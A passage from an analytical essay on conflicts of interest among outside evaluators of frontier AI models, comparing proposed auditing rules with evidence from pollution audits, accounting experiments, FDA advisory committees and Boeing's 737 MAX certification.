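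Suppose (the figures are invented) that a reviewer with ties to the developer has full access to a model and finds 80% of its dangerous flaws, but plays down a quarter of those she finds because she hopes to be invited back. She properly reports 60% of the flaws. A reviewer without ties who can only prompt the model finds 40% and reports them all. The first reviewer is more useful as long as she plays down less than half of what she finds. Readers who assume she reports everything will still be overconfident, so this is an argument for using her and disclosing her ties.

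Access can also weaken independence. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluator's independence or results if she has no privacy from the developer. A company that can watch her tests could prepare for them or train its next model on them. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data. SecureBio guards against this by keeping some tasks private and checking whether models do suspiciously better on those it has shared.

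The invented example also assumes that a reviewer has to accept a tie to get good access. This is often true today, but only because developers decide whom to let in. Under draft EU rules described by the Future of Life Institute (2026), the European Commission's powers would cover access to model weights, hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. Experts working for the Commission could then see as much as an insider without the developer's goodwill. But freedom from ties doesn't bring access by itself. Charnock and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research each got less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

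### The rules in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose the most detailed scheme for grading ties. They want outside auditors to check a developer's claims about safety and security using non-public information, and to publish their conclusions. In one sample conclusion, the auditors agree with the company that "the risk posed by their models is currently low". That is much closer to an approval than a set of test scores is, so the auditor's ties matter more.

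Brundage and colleagues first rule out a developer's own employees as auditors, though these employees could still test the model and advise. Some companies have internal audit teams that work separately from the people who build products, and may call these teams independent. Brundage and colleagues don't think such a team is independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own.

The paper's main rule for individual outsiders is that no auditor should have a direct financial stake in the company under review. A footnote relaxes this rule, because excluding every expert with equity could leave too few. It applies the ban on direct equity only to the lead auditor, who is responsible for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions. She must also disclose indirect conflicts. Anyone else who works on the audit may keep equity but must disclose it.

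A second rule covers people who have recently left a developer. The authors favour cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, but they worry that a long one could exclude too many of the few experts available. In that case, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor with a very specific technical task. Any of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October could, for example, help an audit team to interpret the company's monitoring records without deciding whether its models were safe. (A dismissed employee might be biased *against* the company, which is another reason to keep her away from the conclusions.)

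An audit firm could evade both rules by putting the name of someone without ties on work done by a subcontractor with ties. Brundage and colleagues reply that firms could do this under any conflict rules. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, and cite research on financial auditing in Britain in which signatures improved the results.

| Tie | Lead auditor | Other people on the audit |
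|---|---|---|
| Shares held directly | Barred | Allowed if disclosed |
| Shares held through a fund | Allowed if disclosed | Allowed if disclosed |
| Recent job at the developer | Barred during any cooling-off period | May do a narrow technical task |
| Pay that depends on the findings | Barred | Barred |

Public registers would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, so readers wouldn't have to rely on disclosures in each report. Audit firms would have to strictly separate auditing from consulting, which Accenture would struggle to do at Anthropic.

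A firm should also avoid depending on one client for a material share of its revenue. In other industries the limit is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that frontier AI may need a higher limit, and a simple calculation supports this. If a firm's only clients were the six companies that signed the White House Accord, and each paid the same, each would provide about 17% of its revenue. A firm that specialised in frontier models would therefore exceed the usual limits unless it also took other kinds of work.

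The paper gives no number. It also doesn't specify how large an auditor's indirect holding could be, such as a stake in a fund that owns shares in a company that owns part of a developer, or how long the cooling-off period should last. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares in time for an audit, so a rule requiring them to sell first could in practice exclude them.

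The paper also does not choose a way to pay auditors. It bars payment that depends on the results, but does not consider this enough. It lists insurers, pools run by regulators, and an industry levy as other possible funding sources, and calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Anthropic's direct funding of Accenture did not advance that goal.

Some evaluators already grade their own ties. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a fair market fee from the companies it works for. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from those companies. It also recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. This recusal rule is stricter than the footnote in *Frontier AI Auditing* because it covers everyone on the team. If a small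 organisation like Apollo can staff its work under this rule, the shortage may be less severe than the footnote suggests, at least for evaluations of modest size.

### AEF-1 and what evaluators disclose under it

AEF-1 is a less ambitious standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. An evaluator who meets them may still have ties. SecureBio, which helped write the standard and has adopted it, groups the conditions under five headings and explains how it meets each.

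The evaluator needs enough resources and, in the words of the standard quoted by Charnock and colleagues, "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". SecureBio asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, and says in its public report if it thinks the access was inadequate.

SecureBio sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money. It discloses which arrangement applied, along with other potential conflicts, in every public report. It never accepts funding that depends on the results or lets a developer control its work. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence.

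The remaining conditions concern the evaluator's control over her methods and analysis, openness about how she got her results, and protection of sensitive information. SecureBio shows its reports to the developer before publication so the developer can identify business secrets. But it does not let developers remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and it tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

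Staff from METR and Transluce also helped write AEF-1, and Transluce has promised to use it to describe its working conditions at OpenAI. Both organisations were among the eight founders of the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, as were SecureBio and the research organisation RAND.

SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released earlier in 2026, is a useful example of a completed disclosure. SecureBio had two versions of the model to test before release, from 2 to 9 April, and OpenAI switched off its filters for biological content for the whole period. A reader can work out that SecureBio had at most six working days, well short of AEF-1's 20, and that a low score would not have been caused by those filters blocking answers. The disclosure helps the reader decide how much weight to give the result, though it doesn't make up for the short testing time.

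METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar list. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a railfree version, the model's raw written reasoning, a setup guide for outside assessors, and updated answers to a questionnaire about its risks. The list shows that METR had good access, and the note about OpenAI's approval of the text shows that METR had limited freedom to publish. SecureBio tested the same model, and its stated policy is to keep control of what it writes. So either the two evaluators had different terms, or SecureBio had less control in practice than its policy states.

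### What the developers' own forum asks for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) addresses similar issues. The Forum's members want outside assessors to have "independence of judgment", technical rigour, a clear method and relevant expertise. For some open-ended tests, they would also accept a developer's own staff if they were sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original assessment.

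The report contains no rule on assessors' shares, fees or past employment, and no request that they disclose them. Without this information, outsiders have to trust the developer that chose the assessor.

The Forum is more specific about protecting its members. It says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and must show that they can keep secrets before they get access. Brundage and colleagues also want strict security, but they want auditors to have enough access to check what the company tells them. One would expect roughly this difference when companies describe how others should examine them. However, the Forum's report is mainly about testing methods, and it describes members' practices rather than setting a standard. It also names sustainable funding for assessors as a subject for further work. In September 2026 the Forum still listed no later technical report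 on third-party assessment.

### Bargaining, accumulation and self-interested drafters

Grading ties gives developers and evaluators a reason to argue about the grade. A ban on significant shareholdings is harder to apply than a ban on all shares, because people can argue that theirs are insignificant, and the person who decides may want the audit to go ahead. This can happen for respectable reasons, as with the revenue limit. The scheme's proponents were already considering a looser limit than other industries use before anyone had applied the scheme.

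Brundage and colleagues respond to the worry about bargaining in several ways. They fix some limits in advance, including the bans on direct equity for lead auditors and on pay that depends on results. They also want an audit team to justify any departure from best practice and disclose it prominently. They propose standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a new oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These answers are good, but the last two are not yet current practice. The four assessors at OpenAI negotiated four different sets of terms in November, so the worry is justified for now.

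Small ties can also add up. Suppose a developer covers an evaluation team's costs, two of the team's members used to work for the developer, a third owns shares in it through a fund, and the whole team would like access to its next model. Each tie might be acceptable on its own, but together they would make most people uneasy. The rules in *Frontier AI Auditing* mostly apply to one person and one tie at a time. Because everyone has to disclose, a reader could see the full list, but someone still has to judge the ties as a whole. METR's conflict policy, the source of Bak-Coleman's test, handles this better because it counts all the ties together.

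Ties can also accumulate across evaluators. Developers in the Frontier Model Forum say that confidence grows when several independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. How much it should grow depends on why the parties might be wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of three evaluators misses 30% of dangerous models. If they err for unrelated reasons, all three miss a given dangerous model only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they err because all three want to please the same developer, they could all miss it up to 30% of the time, and at that limit the second and third evaluators add nothing.

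Grading each evaluator separately won't reveal this problem. It would help to include a reviewer with different ties, such as one paid by an insurer. Brundage and colleagues think insurers have strong financial reasons to want an accurate estimate of the risk.

The people who drafted these rules also have ties. *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024, about 15 months before the paper came out, according to Fortune (2026). He now runs an institute that is developing standards for AI audits. Six of his 47 co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would be subject to the rules. SecureBio helped to write the standard it uses to describe its own work. One could reasonably suspect them of choosing rules they can meet.

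Some of the paper's content counts against this suspicion. It describes how evaluators may soften their conclusions to keep access, an awkward admission for evaluators to sign. It also proposes an oversight body that could revoke their accreditation under standards requiring government approval. Brundage told Fortune that he learned at OpenAI that companies were "figuring out the norms of this kind of thing on their own", so his old job gave him both a tie to the company and a reason to want outside rules. Readers can also judge a rule on its merits, whoever wrote it.

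The suspicion is more useful for finding gaps. The paper's conflict rules limit shares, fees and jobs, but not funding from donors who have invested in a developer. Apollo's norms exclude extra grants from the companies it evaluates, but don't mention grants from those companies' investors. Many evaluators depend on philanthropic money, and Bak-Coleman accused them of overlooking this tie. The obvious remedy is for people who don't depend on such money to help write the next version. Government approval of the standards would provide some of this outside input, if the officials understood the funding well enough to ask about it.

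### Why a minor tie needs no emergency

A necessity exception applies only after a search for a reviewer without conflicts has failed. Under a graded scheme, a lead auditor with a small holding in an index fund could review an ordinary release even if someone with no investments was available. She would disclose the holding, and nobody would have to show that the release was urgent. The graded scheme is stricter when every available expert owns a large direct stake in the developer. A necessity exception might let one of them lead the review, but under the graded scheme nobody could lead it until an expert sold their shares or the developer found someone else.

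In practice the two views overlap, because some of the concessions in *Frontier AI Auditing* depend on qualified reviewers being scarce. One way to separate the views is to ask whether a rule would still make sense if such reviewers were plentiful. The allowance for index funds would, since the holding is too small to influence most people. The allowance for team members with direct equity probably wouldn't, because there would be little reason to use an expert who stood to gain from a launch, even in a junior role.

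That second allowance is in effect a necessity exception for the whole industry, and developers can use it without first searching for experts who have no such ties. It may be justified while experts are scarce, but it should end once there are enough of them, and the paper gives no date or test for that. The authors do want policymakers to monitor whether there are enough auditors once audits become compulsory. Policymakers could use the same information to decide when to extend the ban on direct equity from the lead auditor to everyone on the team.

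## How far ties distort reviewers' judgement

How strictly to treat reviewers with ties depends on how much a tie changes their conclusions. Excluding these reviewers wastes scarce expertise if the effect is very small, but disclosing the tie may not be enough if the effect is large. Researchers have measured the effect among pollution auditors, accountants and drug advisers. None of these studies tested people who evaluate AI models, so applying the results to AI reviewers takes some guesswork.

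### When the client chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat, in western India, requires factories that could pollute heavily to submit an annual audit of their emissions. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who therefore has a reason to please the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state regulator that tested a different arrangement.

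The researchers studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants, and randomly put about half into a new system with four changes. They assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a common fund, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit (about $1,050), while the least accurate earned 35,000.

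The old system was very unreliable. Factories that stayed in it reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, usually less than proper measurements would cost, so some auditors probably took none. The auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but the colleges' own samples showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

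Across all pollutants, the published figures imply that auditors in the old system passed roughly 65% of the readings that should have failed, while those in the new system passed about 14%. The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, polluted less.

Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

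Gujarat already had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could take away a firm's certificate for false reports. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body for AI auditors to have a similar power. In Gujarat, that power did not prevent the false reports, probably because hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

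The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think some would have failed alone. A common fund, for example, does little good if the factory can still choose a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The study is good evidence that an audit becomes unreliable when the client chooses the auditor and pays too little for real work, and nobody checks the result. Because the changes were tested together, it doesn't prove that payment by the client corrupts an audit.

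Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture shares the first of these features but probably not the second. AI evaluations are also much harder to check. A second team could sample the same chimney about ten days after the auditor, but two teams can test the same AI model and honestly disagree about whether it is dangerous, which makes leniency harder to catch, even for the evaluator herself.

### When reviewers believe their own bias

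Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for unnoticed bias in three experiments. In the first, 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told -

 at the start of each case - that the company had hired them as its auditor. The other half read that they worked for an outside investor who was thinking of buying into the company. The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. (Nine participants later withdrew their answers.)

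The gap is modest, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 4% of the time. But it took very little to create it, since the client was imaginary and the auditors gained nothing by approving its accounts. They also had reasons to be on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, whose conviction they feared would reflect badly on them.

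The other two experiments each recruited 112 people through newspapers and on university campuses. A buyer and a seller negotiated over a fictional company, each advised by an agent. The agents also privately estimated the company's true value for the experimenters. They had a reason to be objective, because they earned a bonus if they came close to $14 million, the value a panel of professors had settled on. In the second experiment, the sellers' agents still estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

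The agents knew their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these account for only about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million.

Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents earned their money. Some got a flat fee, some shared in the client's gains, and some could hope for future business from the client. This made no significant difference to their private estimates. In the third experiment, every agent got the same fee, but some never met their clients while others spent a few minutes getting to know them. The bias appeared again. Agents who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased, but the difference was not significant.

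These experiments do not establish that money and friendship are harmless. Each had only 56 agents in six conditions, or about nine per condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agents also stood to gain only a few dollars, far less than a reviewer might gain from owning shares in Anthropic before it lists. On the other hand, the agents did not risk prosecution, and Moore and colleagues accept that this risk might restrain a real auditor.

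The results suggest that an evaluator who takes no payment can still be biased. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but an employee who came to think of herself as part of OpenAI's team could favor the company without noticing. She couldn't reliably correct for this, since the agents failed to do so even when they were paid to be accurate. Other experiments have tested whether readers can correct for the bias once they know about the tie.

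### Which ties matter most

The committees that advise the FDA on new drugs provide evidence from real decisions, because waivers let some members take part despite a financial interest. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the votes of members with and without ties to drug companies, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

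Members whose only tie was to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties, with odds 1.49 times as high. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor, a member tied only to the sponsor would have a chance of about 60%. For members who had served on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times those of members with no ties, which would mean a chance of about 83% on the same assumption. But members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with no ties.

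Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) found that committee members who owned part of the sponsor, or gave paid talks for it alone, were more likely to vote in its favour. But members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

This supports grading ties rather than treating them all alike. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, likewise said at a conference that AJMC covered that conflicts "can be a big deal" but that people have to look at the nature of the tie.

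An adviser who works for three rival drug companies has little reason to favour one of them. Similarly, an evaluator that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may be more even-handed than one that works only with OpenAI. But it might still be too lenient with all three, since any of them could deny access to an evaluator known to be strict. Drug advisers' votes show no clear sign of this leniency, but those advisers don't need a company's permission to see the evidence.

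Because Pham-Kanter's study was not an experiment, the ties may not have caused the votes. Companies presumably prefer advisers who already think well of their products. An adviser who has worked with the sponsor may also understand the drug better and be right to support it. The study compared the votes of advisers with and without ties, but did not assess whether those votes were right. It also relied on interests that members had reported. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to representatives whose organisations take money from drug companies. Such ties resemble those of AI evaluators who depend on donors with stakes in a developer.

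Other researchers have found smaller effects. A team led by Peter Lurie examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a weak relationship between conflicts and votes, Pink Sheet reported. Excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, described another paper that reached a similar conclusion about outcomes. A study the FDA commissioned in 2009 found no statistically significant relationship.

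These findings are compatible because at the median meeting only about 13% of members had a reported conflict, which is one or two people on a committee of twelve. If each is 10 percentage points more likely to vote for the sponsor, the sponsor's expected total rises by less than a fifth of a vote. But an AI developer may rely on just two or three outside evaluators, all of whom need its permission to test the next model. There is then no majority without ties to outvote them, so a bias that hardly matters on an FDA committee could decide the result.

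Ties to a developer's rival may instead bias reviewers against a release. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined published reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. All four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry were favourable, and all four funded by its competitors were unfavourable. Seven of ten with government or nonprofit funding were favourable. Eight industry reviews are too few to measure the bias, but they are a reason to be wary when a developer's competitor objects to a release.

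### When employees certify their employer's product

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of aircraft certification to the manufacturers, under a programme that Congress mandated, as Good Morning America explained. Boeing pays the employees, called authorised representatives, who check on the FAA's behalf that the company's designs meet the agency's rules. An AI developer whose safety staff approved its models on behalf of a regulator would have much the same arrangement.

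Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported on what had gone wrong, including how Boeing employees had worked on the FAA's behalf.

According to the report, as quoted by AirInsight, the FAA's oversight structure created "inherent conflicts of interest that have jeopardized the safety of the flying public". The investigators documented several cases in which authorised representatives did not give the FAA important information. Business Jet Traveler described one from 2016, in which a representative raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

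In that case the employee had seen a problem and objected to the company. The regulator did not hear the objection, so from the outside the employee's silence looked like approval. Pressure on representatives was also fairly common. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure" (The New Daily, 2020).

The FAA's own staff did not always stop Boeing either. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reported the finding that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Those managers did not work for Boeing, so replacing every authorised representative with a government employee would not have been enough if their managers could still give in to the company.

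The case is good evidence of how a tie can silence a reviewer, but not of how often this happens. Congress investigated because two aircraft had crashed, and the staff of the committee's majority party wrote the report. They also blamed competition with Airbus, Boeing's secrecy and the faulty design of MCAS. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that manufacturers almost everywhere give employees certification duties. Most aircraft certified this way don't crash, so the practice isn't enough on its own to cause a disaster. The survey counted employees who felt pressure, and some of them probably resisted it.

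The problem continued after the crashes. A Senate Commerce Committee document describes a man named Kucera who had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while preparing the same engines to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". By then, the FAA was investigating continued undue pressure at Boeing.

### What METR's experience adds

METR acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report that its working relationships with the companies had affected the process and some of the report's claims. METR takes no payment for these assessments, so the relationships had this influence without a fee, roughly as the experiments with agents would suggest. The admission is unusual and is probably a reason to trust METR more.

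Readers most need to know whether the influence changed the conclusions. METR is well placed to judge this because it knows which claims it altered and why. But an evaluator's own view can't settle the question, since people who know they are biased may still greatly underestimate how biased they are. A better test would be to give the same evidence to a second team with no working relationship with the companies and see whether it reached the same conclusions.

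METR's review of Anthropic's case on automated research comes a little closer to a test of how far ties distort judgement. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make to its report. Each has an appendix describing the review process and how the two versions differ, so readers can see how METR's position developed after it dealt with the company.

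METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is still critical of the rigour of Anthropic's overall argument and of its use of a survey about how people used the model. METR thinks the survey provides little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. METR had also found in earlier research that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

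The criticism is reassuring, but we can't tell from one published objection how many others METR softened or dropped. To estimate that, researchers could adapt the auditing experiment by giving evaluators identical test records, telling half that the developer had commissioned the review and half that an insurer had, and comparing how many in each group approved the model.

### What an approval is worth

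The value of a biased reviewer's approval depends on how often she ignores problems she has found. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 have a flaw serious enough to rule out release. A reviewer detects 70 of these flaws and raises false alarms about 45 (5%) of the 900 sound models.

If she is honest, she rejects the 115 models in which she thinks she has found a problem and approves the other 885. Thirty of the approved models are flawed, so an approved model has about a 3.4% chance of being flawed, compared with 10% before review. Of the 115 models she rejects, 70 are flawed, or about 61%.

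Now suppose that a tie leads her to approve 40% of the models in which she finds a problem. She approves 931 models, of which 58 are flawed, so the chance that an approved model is flawed is about 6.2%, and her approval is over 40% less reassuring than it was without the tie. She rejects only 69 models, of which 42 are flawed, so the chance that a rejected model is flawed is still about 61%, exactly as it was before.

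The studies give a rough idea of whether 40% is realistic. From each one, we can estimate how often a reviewer with ties approved when an untied or accurate reviewer would have objected. The last column below applies that rate to the 1,000 imaginary models.

| Reviewer | Share of objections that become approvals | Chance of a flaw after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reviewer | 0% | 3.4% |
| Auditors imagining they worked for the company (Moore and colleagues) | About 10% | 4.1% |
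| Assigned and checked auditors in Gujarat (Duflo and colleagues) | About 14% | 4.4% |
| Drug advisers tied only to the sponsor (Pham-Kanter) | About 20% | 4.8% |
| Tied reviewer in the example | 40% | 6.2% |
| Auditors whom the factory chose in Gujarat (Duflo and colleagues) | About 65% | 7.9% |
| Advisers on the sponsor's own board (Pham-Kanter) | About 66% | 7.9% |

The percentages for drug advisers assume that an untied adviser has an even chance of voting yes, and the studies measured different things, so small differences between the rows don't mean much. But some ties barely reduce the value of an approval, while others remove about two thirds of it. Even in the worst rows, an approval is worth slightly more than no review if readers know how biased the reviewer is. Readers who think she is honest will put the chance of a flaw at 3.4% when it is more than twice that.

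The rejection keeps its full value only if, among other things, the reviewer ignores real flaws and false alarms equally often. If she lets doubtful problems pass but insists on clear ones, her rejection becomes more informative. For example, if she ignores 60% of the false alarms but only 30% of the real flaws, 73% of the models she rejects are flawed. But if real flaws would delay the launch for longer, she might be more tempted to ignore those. If she ignores 60% of the real flaws and 20% of the false alarms, the figure falls to 44%.

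The example also assumes that she looks as hard for problems as an honest reviewer would, but a reviewer who would rather not find any may run fewer tests. If she detects only 50 of the 100 flaws, raises as many false alarms as before, and ignores 40% of both, then 7.4% of the models she approves are flawed, and only 53% of those she rejects are. Her objection is still strong evidence, but it too is weaker than before.

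Finally, a tie makes approval less reliable only if it favours the developer. A reviewer from a rival company might reject every model in which she finds a problem, and also a fifth of those in which she finds none. Her approvals would be as reliable as an honest reviewer's, with 3.4% of approved models flawed, but only 26% of the models she rejected would be flawed.

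## Whether an untainted reviewer can be found or created

A developer that relies on a necessity exception claims that it could find no qualified reviewer without a disqualifying tie. That may be true because too few such people exist, or it may only seem true because the developer gave them too little time or access, which it could have changed. In 2026, qualified reviewers were scarce for some risks, but short deadlines and limited access seem to have constrained most release tests more than staff numbers did.

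### Enough money, too few people

METR, at least, no longer lacks money. CNBC (2026) reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. That is roughly ten times as much per year. Its staff has grown much more slowly, from 20 in early 2024 (TIME, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) to fewer than 50 in October 2026.

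Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, has said that the problem is talent rather than money. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, which relays an interview with Business Insider. The $71 million would pay about 140 people that much for a year, ignoring computing and other costs. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes hiring excellent researchers, some from top PhD programmes. So METR can recruit, but its hiring lags behind the donations it receives.

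Other evaluators are growing too. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) says that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025. Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. But Vals measures how well models perform tasks in particular industries, and its staff may not be able to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

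Release reviews would need roughly 77 people. Suppose six developers each release five important models a year, and every release gets a team of five for 20 business days in each of three areas (biology, hacking and loss of control). That adds up to 9,000 person-days a year, or about 41 full-time jobs. A permanent team of six inside each developer would take another 36 people. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people already do this kind of work full-time.

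These assumptions could be too optimistic. Many of those few hundred people do research rather than reviews, some have disqualifying ties, and releases bunch together, as when Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September. Six people per developer may also be far too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that METR's team of six at Anthropic "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that big banks get whole teams of resident examiners. If each developer needed 30 embedded evaluators, the six developers would need 180, and the shortage would be serious. There are probably enough people to test individual releases, but not enough to watch every developer closely all year.

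### When the developer controls the time and access

SecureBio's test of Astra shows how a review can run out of time even when the reviewers are ready. AEF-1 describes 20 business days as often necessary, but OpenAI agreed to five and SecureBio got four. A bigger team could have run more tests in parallel, but some testing has to happen in sequence because an evaluator needs to see how the model responds before deciding what to try next.

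SecureBio had a similar problem with access when it tested GPT-5.5 in April. Three of its experts spent about 22 hours talking with two versions of the model. The model refused so many of one set of protein-design tasks that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the rest. OpenAI had switched off its external filters, but the model still had its own safety training. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a version without the usual guardrails, so it could provide this kind of access.

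In July, testers told Axios that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to test a model (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, so adding testers to that connection would leave less for each of them. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means "you have to stay on their good side".

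Even a government institute can run out of time to test a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix, but Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration. If a developer is still changing its safeguards just before a launch, no reviewer has enough time to test them, whether or not the reviewer has ties to the developer. The developer could settle the configuration a few weeks earlier or delay the launch.

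It could also let reviewers start much sooner. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training runs in progress, including intermediate versions of the model, and argues that this wouldn't delay a release. METR likewise thinks that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its launch. Late changes would still need a final check, but if METR had already studied a developer's models for months, the developer could hardly claim that no reviewer was available in the two weeks before release.

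Developers do not cause every shortage. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying twenty flaws for a test could cost $2 million, not counting the cost of running it.

Developers also have some security reasons to limit evaluators' access. METR (2026) disclosed two notable security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, in March, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models. METR and its security consultants believe that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. The incidents support having evaluators work on company devices, as they already do at OpenAI, but they aren't a good reason to give evaluators only four days.

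### Government institutes and their politics

The AI Security Institute is probably the most obvious substitute, since no developer pays it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. The British government also set it up quickly, in time for a summit in November 2023, and it had just over 30 staff in London about six months later, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

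But in September 2026 the institute lost access to important models for reasons unrelated to its competence. It had tested Astra before release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to it. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico.

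The Trump administration lifted the block on 11 October, CNA reported. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, he said anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. So the institute depends on the goodwill of the developers and the American government. A critical report could lose Britain the access its ministers had lobbied for, which gives the institute a reason for caution even without a fee.

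The American institute is better placed but faces different pressures. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test models before and after release, though the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. According to CNBC, the president has signalled that he won't impede the industry's growth. Officials who answer to him may therefore hesitate to object to an American launch, although his administration also held back GPT-5.6 for a time. Political pressure can bias a review in either direction, and it can change with an election.

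People also move between the institutes and the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British institute in 2024 to lead its research. Neither move is evidence of misconduct, but a rule on past and future employers would have to cover government reviewers too.

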